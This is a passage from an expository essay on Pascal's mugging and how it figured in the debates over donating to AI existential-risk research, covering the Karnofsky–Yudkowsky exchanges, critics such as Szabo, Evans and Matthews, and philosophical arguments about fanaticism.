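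Yudkowsky had pointed out a symptom of this in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the GiveWell post. One of Karnofsky's charts combined the prior of 0, give or take 1, with an estimate of 10, give or take 1. The formula returned 5, which is nearly impossible under both the prior and the estimate. Yudkowsky thought such a result should make people suspect an error in one of the inputs instead of averaging them. His criticism of that chart is fair, but it is weaker against the mugging formula, because when the error is as large as the claim, 0 is only one standard deviation from the estimate, so the prior and the evidence don't conflict.

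The 2013 reply also warns against counting a prior twice. If the person who made the estimate had already lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, adjusting it again makes it too low. But the reply mainly argues that even a large adjustment can be too small to make existential-risk charity a bad use of money, and it gives two rough calculations to show this.

The calculation for asteroids assumes that an impact big enough to cause extinction happens once every hundred million years, a probability of one in a million per century. Ruling one out for a century therefore saves an expected 10,000 of the world's roughly 10 billion people. Astronomers had ruled out an imminent impact of this size for about $100 million, or $10,000 per life. International aid could save a life for perhaps $1,000. The asteroid search is still as cost-effective as aid if the whole future of humanity is worth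 about ten times as much as everyone now alive.

For AI, the reply uses an estimate by Anna Salamon of SI that research on the risk saves eight expected lives per dollar, counting only people who already exist. If the estimate is either correct or worth nothing, a one in 8,000 chance that it is correct makes the research as effective as aid that costs $1,000 per life saved. Karnofsky's cautious donor, who allows a one in 10,000 chance, would narrowly prefer aid.

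The asteroid figures are hard to dismiss because people can measure both how often impacts occur and what a survey costs. Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar is the kind of number Karnofsky warned about. A donor who assigns it a probability without asking how Salamon arrived at it is again discounting every claim by the same amount. So the reply shows that Karnofsky's argument can't rule out existential-risk work in general, but it does little to support the estimate for AI.

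Karnofsky said that he trusted his intuitions more than the model, and that he would probably keep his objection if the model turned out to be flawed. That was honest, but it makes the mathematics look more like an illustration of his view than a reason for it. He also thought that a proper adjustment was usually too hard to do formally. A donor has to choose which group of actions to average over, and nobody has the figures for any of the obvious groups.

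### Amodei's comments

Amodei defended the post in the comments, and he didn't rely on the formula either. He thought expected value was a fine goal but often a bad working method. He wrote that calculating the value of promoting the rule of law by adding up its effects on millions of people was like explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. It seemed to him that people who accomplish a lot have a good feel for which effects are large and which are small, and that they rarely multiply probabilities by payoffs. Writing the numbers down also makes it tempting to believe them.

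Jonah Sinick, another commenter, replied that charities probably differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that people are bad at noticing such differences by intuition. He thought explicit calculation would be especially useful in choosing between aid and work on global catastrophes. Amodei disagreed, writing that most of the extreme threats people had proposed were poorly understood and fairly far off, and that some might not be real. He argued that a detailed model wouldn't help with a threat people didn't understand well enough to act on, and that acting on one they did understand that well would obviously be worthwhile.

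The existential risks he took seriously at the time were "mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war". He considered an asteroid impact very unlikely and thought nuclear war was best addressed through politics. He called biological warfare an enormous potential problem, but mostly too far in the future to work on. He did not name AI as a risk, though he later gave it a probability of catastrophe far too high to count as Pascalian. His argument in 2011 was mainly about whether private donors could do anything useful, and he doubted he would ever face a real choice between a charity for existential risk and one for poverty.

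### "But if there's even a chance"

Karnofsky turned to AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend SI. He spent only a few paragraphs on the argument from an infinitesimal chance of success, which he called a form of Pascal's mugging, and referred readers to his two 2011 posts.

Most of his essay was about whether SI's work would do any good. SI hoped to develop a theory for building a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals are close enough to human values that it would improve the world instead of wiping people out. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that SI had built such an AI, with a safety proof that it considered airtight and that a hundred brilliant experts had checked. He still thought that switching the AI on would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them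 first.

He preferred what he called "tool" AI to agents. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows you the best one, but leaves the driving to you. Almost all the software he knew of worked like this, and he thought a very capable AI could too. A safe tool might even help people work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that SI had published almost nothing on the difference between tools and agents, and seemed to assume that any advanced AI would be an agent. He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

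None of these numbers is Pascalian. Karnofsky thought that launching the wrong kind of AI would very likely cause a catastrophe, and he did not put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion. He listed several common doubts about the danger itself, such as whether advanced AI would arrive soon or be as powerful as SI expected. He wrote that if those had been his only objections, he would have found SI's case strong enough to justify investing in it.

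His low opinion of SI came largely from its record. It had few impressive endorsements, it had passed up chances to test itself against outside standards, and in 2009 it had lost more than a fifth of its annual budget to theft. He also suspected that SI's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it, because SI was encouraging people to build agents. This weakens the argument from enormous stakes, because if a donation is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, higher stakes strengthen the case against donating.

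Karnofsky still regarded existential risk as a promising cause for donors, and he planned to investigate it further. He suggested that people determined to give to it put the money in a fund until better organizations appeared.

### Low odds and poor evidence

Two months after Karnofsky's essay, the computer scientist Nick Szabo warned in *Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012) against movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with huge consequences. He confirmed in the comments that he meant singularitarians, who expect machines smarter than humans to transform the world. He included the economist Robin Hanson among them, who had suggested one of the more promising answers to Yudkowsky's original puzzle.

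Szabo argued that when people give a speculative event a one-in-a-thousand chance, they usually mean that they have very little evidence about it, whereas a lottery has known odds. In a passage that *Probability* (2013) reprints, he wrote that there is usually no practical way to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from a chance of one in a billion. For a $1 billion prize, the first chance is worth $1 million and the second is worth $1. With evidence this poor, a small new fact could change the estimate enormously, and he thought it was more likely to lower the estimate than raise it.

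This is the most persuasive form of the objection, but it needs one more step, because poor evidence alone doesn't make a gamble worthless. Suppose you have a chance at a $1 billion prize and think the odds are equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in a billion. An expected value calculation uses the average of the two probabilities, which is about one in 2,000, so the chance is worth about $500,000. That is still half of what it would be worth if you knew the odds were one in 1,000, because the higher probability dominates the average.

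The argument still needs a reason to think that the estimates are too high. Szabo suggested one in his remarks on human imagination and bias. People notice vivid disasters and overlook the many mundane ways in which nothing happens. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) describes another reason, which doesn't depend on bias. If you pick the option with the highest estimated value, you tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. If ten charities are each worth exactly 1, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 2.5. A donor who picks that charity should expect to be disappointed, even though each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

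The rougher the estimates are, the worse this problem gets, so anyone who searches a long list of speculative catastrophes for the largest product of probability and stakes is likely to choose one with a badly inflated estimate. Karnofsky's adjustment is one way to correct for this. Coverage Critic is more doubtful about the whole method and argues that it is a mistake to try to understand all uncertainty in terms of precise probabilities.

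A LessWrong commenter reasonably replied to Szabo that we can dismiss a perpetual motion machine in advance because the laws of physics forbid it, but nobody had comparable knowledge that work on AI safety was impossible or even extremely hard. The commenter added that the size of the consequences was no reason to think that people couldn't influence them. Another reader objected that a donation to SI matters only if SI succeeds where everyone else would have failed. He thought SI's supporters were leaving out all the other people who might solve the problem, much as Pascal left the rival gods out of his wager.

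### Evans and Matthews

By 2015 the objection had reached a wider public. Dylan Evans, who ran a company called Projection Point, made it in *The Great AI Swindle* (Evans 2015), an essay for the website Edge. He wrote that superintelligent machines did pose some danger but that humanity faced many "more pressing and more probable risks" this century. He presented Pascal's mugging as the error behind the worry. He wrote that it was easy to make the sums come out right if you invented billions of future people who live for billions of years, perhaps as software, and are far happier than anyone alive today.

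Evans thought intelligent people fell for this because it flattered them to think they might save mankind, and because it brought some of them a good income from rich donors. These would be reasons to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. Evans also never said how improbable he thought the danger was, or why. An event can be less likely than a pandemic or a war and still be millions of times more likely than a mugger having magic powers. He cited GiveWell's refusal to endorse any of the new AI organizations as support for his view, but didn't mention that Karnofsky had refused to endorse SI for quite different reasons and found the wider cause promising.

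Dylan Matthews put numbers on the objection in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, 2015), his report on a conference of effective altruists at Google's campus in California. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Matthews admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming, but he worried that its computer scientists had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

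Matthews complained that the probabilities in the argument were "literally just made up". Perhaps giving $1,000 to MIRI, as SI was by then called, would cut the risk of extinction by 0.00000000000000001, which is 10^-17. Or perhaps it would cut the risk by a second decimal with so many more zeros that they filled most of a line. He multiplied both by Bostrom's 10^52 future lives:

- 10^52 × 10^-17 = 10^35 lives, which makes it a brilliant donation
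- 10^52 × 10^-65 = 10^-13 lives, which makes it a miserable one

The argument works only if someone can say which number is right, and he did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to do that.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that we do know, because nothing anyone would seriously discuss has a probability that low. He read the second decimal as 10^-66, though the product that Matthews gave implies 10^-65. To show how small this is, he told a story about a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence. A tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and he lands on a building just as terrorists blow it up. A newspaper then settles on his face, reporting that the 2016 election between Trump and Sanders has ended in an exact tie. It also carries the winning lottery numbers, which match his ticket, and he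 had won the same lottery the week before. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event:

10^-12 × 10^-16 × 10^-15 × 10^-4 × 10^-2 × 10^-16 = 10^-65

So on the lower of Matthews's two guesses, a $1,000 donation is no more likely to prevent a catastrophe than this chain of accidents is to happen. Alexander argued more broadly that made-up numbers still have to be believable. If no believable number changes the conclusion, it doesn't matter much that the number is made up. He added that Matthews couldn't avoid the problem by doubting AI in particular, because the same argument about future lives applies to giant asteroid strikes, whose yearly chance is well known and vastly higher than 10^-66.

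Alexander wins the argument about 10^-65, but Matthews made his own case harder than he needed to by accepting Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives. With Bostrom's modest estimate of 10^16 lives, reducing the risk by 10^-17 would save a tenth of a life, so even the "brilliant" donation would be worse than spending the $1,000 on aid. Reducing it by 10^-8 would save 100 million lives. Both reductions pass Alexander's test, and choosing between them requires the kind of knowledge that Matthews said nobody had.

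A donation might also do harm, so the change in risk is the probability that the money prevents a catastrophe minus the probability that it causes one. If each probability is one in a billion, which is not an absurd number, the difference is zero. If Karnofsky was right about SI, the difference for a donation to SI was negative. Alexander's rule that nothing is ever 10^-66 applies to the probability of an event, but the difference between two probabilities can be arbitrarily small. The argument from stakes therefore needs some evidence that the donation is more likely to help than to harm, not just a plausible story about how it might help.

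*A response to Matthews on AI risk*, written soon after the Vox article, criticized its facts and background research but called it more substantial than most such criticism. Matthews later changed his mind about much of what he had written. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) argues that early sceptics like him trusted institutional consensus and past experience too much, and that a decade of rapid progress in AI has shown how badly mainstream institutions predict such changes. A response by henryaj, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, describes him as lamenting how wrong he had been. His reversal is good evidence that sceptics underestimated AI, but weaker evidence about whether $1,000 given to MIRI in 2015 reduced the risk by 10^-8, by 10^-17 or not at all.

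### Three different complaints

The critics used the same terms but made at least three different complaints. Evans objects that the probability is tiny. This is the only complaint that fits the definition of a Pascalian argument, and a well-supported higher estimate would answer it. A tiny probability is also not enough on its own to dismiss a risk. The search for dangerous asteroids addresses a risk of about one in a million per century, and few people consider it a Pascal's mugging. Astronomers know the odds reasonably well, and a telescope can find the asteroid if there is one.

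Szabo and Matthews complain that the probability is ungrounded. Raising it doesn't help, since someone can make up 20% as easily as 10^-17. Better evidence would help, as would showing that the decision is the same across the whole range of believable probabilities. Karnofsky's 2011 model discounts claims that are both large and poorly measured, but a modest claim with the same evidence can keep much of its value.

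The complaint that the effort will not help is about the difference probability. Karnofsky's case against SI was mostly of this kind, as were Amodei's doubts about what private donors could do. People were still arguing about it in 2026, in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*. One commenter doubted that the AI safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because companies had commercial reasons to do that work anyway. Another acknowledged an argument that the movement had done more harm than good by speeding up AI.

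## The advocates' reply that the risk was never small

When critics said an AI catastrophe was too improbable to worry about, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute (SI) replied that it wasn't improbable. They also complained that critics kept answering an argument from tiny probabilities, which SI itself rejected. The complaint is partly fair, but some of the evidence against it comes from Yudkowsky.

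### Large payoffs and small probabilities

Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) began with a lunch conversation in which he remarked that known physics seems to rule out an infinite future, but could be wrong. If it is, he said, losing an infinite future would outweigh every finite mistake a person or a species could make. His companion asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky had often heard the same question about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them.

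He replied that Pascal's wager is flawed because the probability is tiny and because other gods offer equally large payoffs for doing the opposite, not because the payoff is large. He thought people noticed a large payoff, recognized "the Pascal's wager fallacy", and assumed both flaws were present without checking. In his reconstruction, they reason that cryonics has a large payoff, so the argument for it would work even if the probability were tiny. From this they conclude, without support, that the probability is tiny and that there's no point in thinking about it.

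That is correct as logic, but it doesn't tell anyone what the probability is. A later exchange among Yudkowsky's readers shows how much work remains. One of them assumed that the usual case for cryonics was a tiny chance of a monumental benefit. Another answered with his own estimates:

- 95% that preserving the brain's information preserves the mind
- 80% that freezing keeps the information
- 30% that a future society learns to recover it
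- 20% that his provider keeps him frozen and somebody chooses to revive him

The product is about 4.6%, which is not Pascalian. A third reader then pointed out that the estimate left out the chance of dying in a way that ruins the brain. Someone who had looked up the figures for his own age group put the share of sudden or destructive deaths above 50%, which would cut the estimate by more than half. Even 2% is far above one in a billion, but an estimate that high can still be mostly guesswork.

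The 2009 post doesn't argue that AI is dangerous. To argue that, Yudkowsky needed a way to judge the probability of an event that had never happened.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the problem in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), using a story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Their colleague Isidor Rabi had already raised it with Fermi, who said "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons, which might make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said, "Well, ten per cent."

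Rabi replied that a ten per cent chance is not remote if it means we may die. He said he would be alarmed if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

Yudkowsky took this as a story about a bad estimate, though many people would take it as a success for multiplying a low probability by a high stake. He knew of no physical reason to put the chance of a chain reaction as low as ten per cent, and he thought one was the natural thing to expect from what physicists already knew. He suspected that Fermi was posing as a solemn doubter and had made the number up. If Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he might have said one per cent, one in ten thousand, or whatever would get him "off the hook".

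It is easy to make an event look improbable. One method is to list every step the event requires and multiply the probabilities. Four steps with a one in ten chance each give one in 10,000. But the same person may never list the different ways the event could happen, and ten independent routes with a one in ten chance each give about a 65% chance that at least one occurs. Another method is to class Szilard with people who think the fate of the world depends on them, nearly all of whom are wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should chase tiny chances of huge payoffs, but he argued that anyone who adopts that rule must also stop using such methods to produce tiny probabilities. Someone who does only the first is "half-rational", in the words of his title, and will ignore every real danger.

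Yudkowsky's reading of the physics is open to question. When the three men talked, nobody had measured whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Herbert Anderson, who worked with Fermi in the laboratory, later said that nothing known then guaranteed it. Several of Yudkowsky's readers raised this, and one noticed that Fermi's doubt was about the neutrons, and that he thought the chain reaction would follow "of course". Ten per cent may have been a reasonable guess about an unmeasured quantity. Rabi's point doesn't depend on whether the guess was too low, since ten per cent was already enough to act on.

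The story also benefits from hindsight, since we remember Fermi's doubt mainly because he was wrong. One reader offered fusion power as a case where pessimists had been right for decades. Yudkowsky's second example was molecular nanotechnology, which he expected to work because current physical models implied it should. He called it a "modern issue which is still open", so it couldn't yet show that his method worked.

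Yudkowsky also proposed a test that discards any rule of reasoning that would doom the planet if we really did face a high-stakes danger. The test makes more sense as a demand that evidence be able to change our minds than as a literal rule. Taken literally, it would rule out refusing Pascal's mugger, since refusing is a disaster if the mugger is honest. Near the end of the essay, he objects to rules that make it impossible in practice for anyone to conclude that the planet is on fire. He had the same objection to the leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*.

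The advocates never agreed on how small a Pascalian probability is. The 2013 essay opens by warning against planning a life around a one in 10,000 chance. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was usually happy to ignore a one-off chance of 0.1%. He said he would be uncomfortable building his life around even a 10% chance, though 10% was much too high to leave out of a major strategic decision. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* sets a far lower threshold. It suggests 10^-10 as a reasonably Pascalian number and criticizes people who put a risk at one in 1,000 and then worry that working on it is a Pascal's wager. A baseline risk of one in ten exceeds all of these thresholds, but one in 2,000 would be Pascalian by Yudkowsky's standard and ordinary by the second essay's.

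### SI's disavowals

Yudkowsky had rejected tiny-probability arguments for taking AI risk seriously well before the 2013 essay. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's 2011 post, he wrote that he had told other people at SI "over and over" to stop using them, and that if they couldn't argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact, they shouldn't bother. He thought multiplying a small probability by a huge stake was a way to shut down debate, and that listeners were right to suspect the speaker would have done badly if the debate had continued. He said he believed smarter-than-human AI had a very large probability of an extremely large impact, and that people could do something about it.

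In 2013 he wrote that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim" all Pascalian reasoning about existential risk. One practical reason he gave was that humanity faces several dangerous technologies at once, so if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, some other project should have a better chance of an equally large effect. He added that one more dollar given to a large effort will always raise its probability of success by only a very small amount, and he didn't count this as Pascal's wager.

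He also held that the stakes were astronomical. In another LessWrong discussion he wrote that existential risk outranks other philanthropy because of the value of future galaxies, not the lives of people alive today. His argument multiplied a large probability by an astronomical stake, so critics who distrusted the stake could still object to it.

Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, answered Karnofsky at length in 2012. He had already responded to a draft of the criticism, saying that the complaints were either correct or ones that SI had not yet dealt with in clear writing, and Karnofsky printed that response at the top of the essay. Only a few lines of Muehlhauser's full reply were about Pascal's mugging. He said that SI leaders such as Yudkowsky didn't argue from small probabilities, and that SI held that "the probability of a large impact is not tiny".

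His case for working on AI was that machines will eventually do most tasks, since they are easy to copy and modify, and that they won't necessarily do what we like. Research could improve the odds, and hardly anyone was doing it. This argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability. But "not tiny" covers everything from 1% to 99%, and Muehlhauser didn't say where in that range his estimate fell. He called an existential catastrophe this century "plausible". One LessWrong commenter warned that people like Karnofsky would keep seeing a Pascal's mugging until SI showed that the risk was higher than they believed and that donations could reduce it. The criticism was reasonable, because an organization that rests its case on a high probability should give an estimate of it.

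Muehlhauser also quoted Bostrom's claim that the expected loss from existential risk is so enormous that reducing the risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone concerned with humankind as a whole. Karnofsky rejected that claim and added that Muehlhauser had explained how much good it would do to handle AI well, but not how likely a donor was to help. He thought their disagreement came partly from a difference in worldview connected to Pascal's mugging, and Muehlhauser, who was SI's director, agreed.

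When Dylan Matthews wrote about AI risk in Vox, MIRI (formerly SI) replied in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) that it considered an AI catastrophe "high-probability if we do nothing to avert it", and would give the research a lower priority if it thought the risk very unlikely. It did not want effective altruists to donate "just in case", and it expected those who strongly disagreed about where AI was heading to work on something else.

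The post also explained Bostrom's remark, on a panel at the conference Matthews attended, that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews and others apparently took him to mean that the risk was speculative. When MIRI asked him, Bostrom said he had meant the chance that any one member of the audience would save the world, which is the difference probability rather than the baseline. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

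Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI risk* made the fullest case that Matthews had misrepresented the advocates' argument. Carey pointed out that MIRI had disowned the mugging argument years earlier and that Yudkowsky had invented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. Matthews had also questioned whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, and whether AIs might work as tools instead of agents. Carey thought that someone uncertain about such questions should give probabilities nearer 50% than 10^-50, and that Matthews had mistaken deep uncertainty for deep scepticism.

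Carey is right that these doubts can't produce a number like 10^-50. If each of the three were an independent coin toss and a catastrophe required all three to come up badly, its probability would still be 12.5%. But Matthews was asking what a $1,000 donation would achieve, and the chance of it making a difference could be minuscule even if the chance of a catastrophe were 12.5%. A commenter made roughly this point. He read Matthews as saying that researchers had no better evidence for a 10^-15 chance of success than for any other tiny chance. He also noted that Matthews had never claimed that MIRI endorsed the mugging. Matthews had attributed it to people at the conference, where the commenter had heard the same argument.

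### Whether the critics attacked a straw man

Karnofsky always said that he had heard the argument from supporters. In one LessWrong discussion he wrote that many readers thought Pascal's mugging-type arguments were enough to make a charity outstanding. Yudkowsky asked who these people were, since he opposed the mugging himself and was fairly sure that most of LessWrong would refuse to pay. Another commenter suggested testing them by offering 3↑↑↑3 units of utility in return for everything in their bank account. Very few people would accept, but the offer tests only whether someone would pay the mugger in the 2007 puzzle. Karnofsky meant donors who thought a small chance of success was good enough when the stakes were so high, and they could easily refuse the mugger.

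Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky again in a recorded *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). Karnofsky said that people used to ask him what he thought of MIRI. When he explained that he disagreed with its strategy and wasn't impressed by the organization, they would answer, "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and the conversation always ended there. He made clear that he wasn't accusing Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser of saying this.

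He also thought the way people arrived at these chances was absurd. They had no idea whether something would happen, so they felt obliged to give it at least a one in a thousand chance. Yudkowsky, the founder of SI, agreed with its critic that this was a mistake, and said he had tried to explain to people what was wrong with it.

Muehlhauser supplied an example of his own. He had found a LessWrong comment by someone who had donated because of a talk that Anna Salamon gave at SI's 2009 conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky had checked the video of a Salamon talk during an earlier argument, after promising to disown it if it gave Friendly AI no better than a one in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He found these figures:

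- 80% that somebody eventually builds advanced AI
- 80% that it kills us if it has no safeguards
- 40% that we manage to build the safeguards
- 30% that current work is the reason we manage

The probabilities multiply to 7.7%, which the talk gave as 7%. Yudkowsky said this was no Pascal's wager, and that sane people start internet companies at such odds. His opponent in the thread found the 30% indefensible, because it requires that we all die without this particular work and survive with it. He also pointed to an older discussion where supporters had talked about chances more like one in 2,000. By 2014, according to Muehlhauser, Salamon no longer thought her estimate was robust.

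This suggests one way that people ended up arguing from tiny chances without SI telling them to. The talk gave a respectable probability and an enormous stake. Some listeners doubted the probability, but the stake was so large that they could lower the probability a great deal and still reach the same conclusion. Karnofsky had a similar complaint about Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which concludes that existential risk is the thing to work on without accounting for whether other people are already working on it. He thought most supporters had followed its reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that a conclusion reached that way "can't possibly be right".

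Two years later Karnofsky described his early dealings with SI in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. He recalled that most of the supporters he met had shared his doubts about the organization's abilities and plans, but backed it because they thought that with so much at stake "even an infinitesimal chance" was enough to put it ahead of every other charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them, even though MIRI had "consistently opposed arguments of this type". His memory of events up to nine years earlier may not be exact, but it matches what he wrote in 2012 and said in 2014, and he had no reason to invent it. By 2016 he agreed with MIRI that the danger was real.

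Karnofsky changed his mind without coming to accept bets on small chances. In June 2010 he had already written on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. The lack of support from experts held him back for years. He assumed that computer scientists had strong arguments against SI but weren't bothering to make them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI, he found that most were uninterested in SI's concerns or reluctant to discuss them, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared, he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The critics Karnofsky read didn't persuade him, and none of them used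 his own argument about tools and agents.

His change of mind shows that the case for AI risk could persuade someone who had rejected "even a chance" arguments for years. It is weaker evidence that the probability was high, because he had mostly learned that the strong counterarguments he expected didn't exist.

Other prominent advocates didn't argue from tiny chances either. Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype and later co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, once told the philosopher Huw Price that he considered himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working on AI safety, when asked for their chance of human extinction within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50% rather than one in a sextillion. But the essay admits that "some very silly people" did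 reason from tiny probabilities about the long-term future. A commenter replied that high estimates don't meet the objection, because the small probability that critics have in mind is the chance that septillions of people will ever live, and a high risk of extinction makes that chance smaller.

Some people at SI had used the argument too, since Yudkowsky had to tell his colleagues "over and over" to stop. Once he had said so in public, SI's official position was clear, and it stayed the same after the change of name, but supporters kept using the argument for longer. *My expected value is bigger than yours* quotes Matthews, who in 2015 called it "the common response" to his doubts. Carey didn't deny that people had said it, but answered that if the argument was annoying even people at an effective altruism conference, those using it should probably stop.

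Karnofsky wasn't attacking a straw man, since he had repeatedly encountered the argument and said from the start that SI's leaders seemed to reject it. Matthews also reported a real argument, but he could have asked the MIRI staff at the conference whether they accepted it and told his readers that they didn't. Dylan Evans did attack a straw man when he presented Pascal's mugging as the error behind the whole worry, because by 2015 the man who coined the term had been telling his own side for at least four years not to argue that way.

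## The view that tiny chances of vast outcomes should count

Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about the Singularity Institute, but both thought that a tiny chance of a vast payoff was a bad reason to act. Some philosophers reject this assumption and defend fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, can be better than a modest good that is guaranteed, as long as the outcome is good enough. Few of them find this view attractive, and they accept it mainly because the alternatives look worse.

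### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas introduce the problem with a story. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. You keep accepting until you have made 50,000 trades.

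| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | about 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^-22 |

You almost certainly die that night. But it is hard to say where you went wrong, because every trade multiplied your expected years of life by 9.99.

If each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. That conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. You could avoid it by refusing one of the trades, which they call timidity. At some point you would then hold a ticket so good that no number of extra years could make up for a slightly smaller chance. The devil can make that drop in probability as small as you like by using a longer chain of trades.

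You could also give up transitivity, the rule that an option better than a second one must also be better than anything the second one beats. You would then prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. The devil could sell you back your original ticket for a fee and start again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option aside, though they think readers may reasonably find it more plausible after seeing the problems with the other two.

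### What it costs to refuse a trade

The usual way to justify refusing to gamble on a tiny chance of a vast outcome is to put a ceiling on utility. But refusing also has consequences in cases with no tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a one in ten chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next modification raises the usual result to 100,000 and lowers the result of a malfunction to 998. After a thousand modifications, the machine saves 10^1003 lives when it works and none when it malfunctions.

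The raffle once offered a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives and now offers a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003. If a timid theory ranks the new raffle no higher than the old one, it must reject at least one modification that makes the machine save ten times as many lives 99% of the time and lose a single life otherwise.

A ceiling also makes the value of helping people depend on events that nobody can affect. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe may already be close to the ceiling. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have only trivial value.

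Timidity is even harder to defend when the outcomes are bad. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) defines fanaticism to include disasters, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Someone who denies this has to hold that, past some point, making a disaster much larger can't outweigh making it slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that further years of suffering ever become less bad in this way.

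### What it costs to accept them all

Accepting every trade leads to odd results too. For any payoff, a fanatic would prefer a 1/2 chance of some larger one. She would prefer a 1/4 chance of a still larger payoff to getting that one for certain, and so on. Beckstead and Thomas combine these chances into one gamble, a general version of the St Petersburg game. The fanatic must rank this gamble above every prize it could pay, so whatever she wins, she would rather swap it for another turn.

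Infinite payoffs cause more problems. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life beats any guaranteed lifespan, the same chance of an infinite life must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to searching for infinite value instead, even as the chance of success fell.

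In practice this may matter less than it seems, because a flourishing civilization is probably also best placed to find infinite value, if there is any. But the reasons for ordinary choices would still become very strange. The main reason to avoid smoking might be the chance of living until someone discovers how to give you an infinitely good life, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

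Beckstead and Thomas call the result a paradox and find all three options deeply unpalatable, so they don't endorse any of them. They add that even someone who thinks fanaticism is probably false may have trouble avoiding it. If you handle uncertainty about moral theories by maximizing expected utility, and give any weight to a theory with unbounded utilities, your combined utilities are also unbounded. They think this could equally be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty that way.

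### Wilkinson's argument from ancient history

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that a tiny chance of a vast outcome can outweigh a certain but smaller benefit. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that funding the research leads to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition favors the bednets, but he thinks we should overrule it.

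He gives evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to distrust our reaction to the positronium research. But the devil's trades also depend on intuition, and nobody has a reliable sense of how much better 10^694 years would be than 10^693.

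Wilkinson's strongest argument doesn't rely on intuitions about huge payoffs. It starts with someone who rejects fanaticism and holds that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a one in a million chance of saving any number of lives. Wilkinson counts the value of everything that ever happens, including events in ancient Egypt. This person can't change those events but is unsure how good or bad they were.

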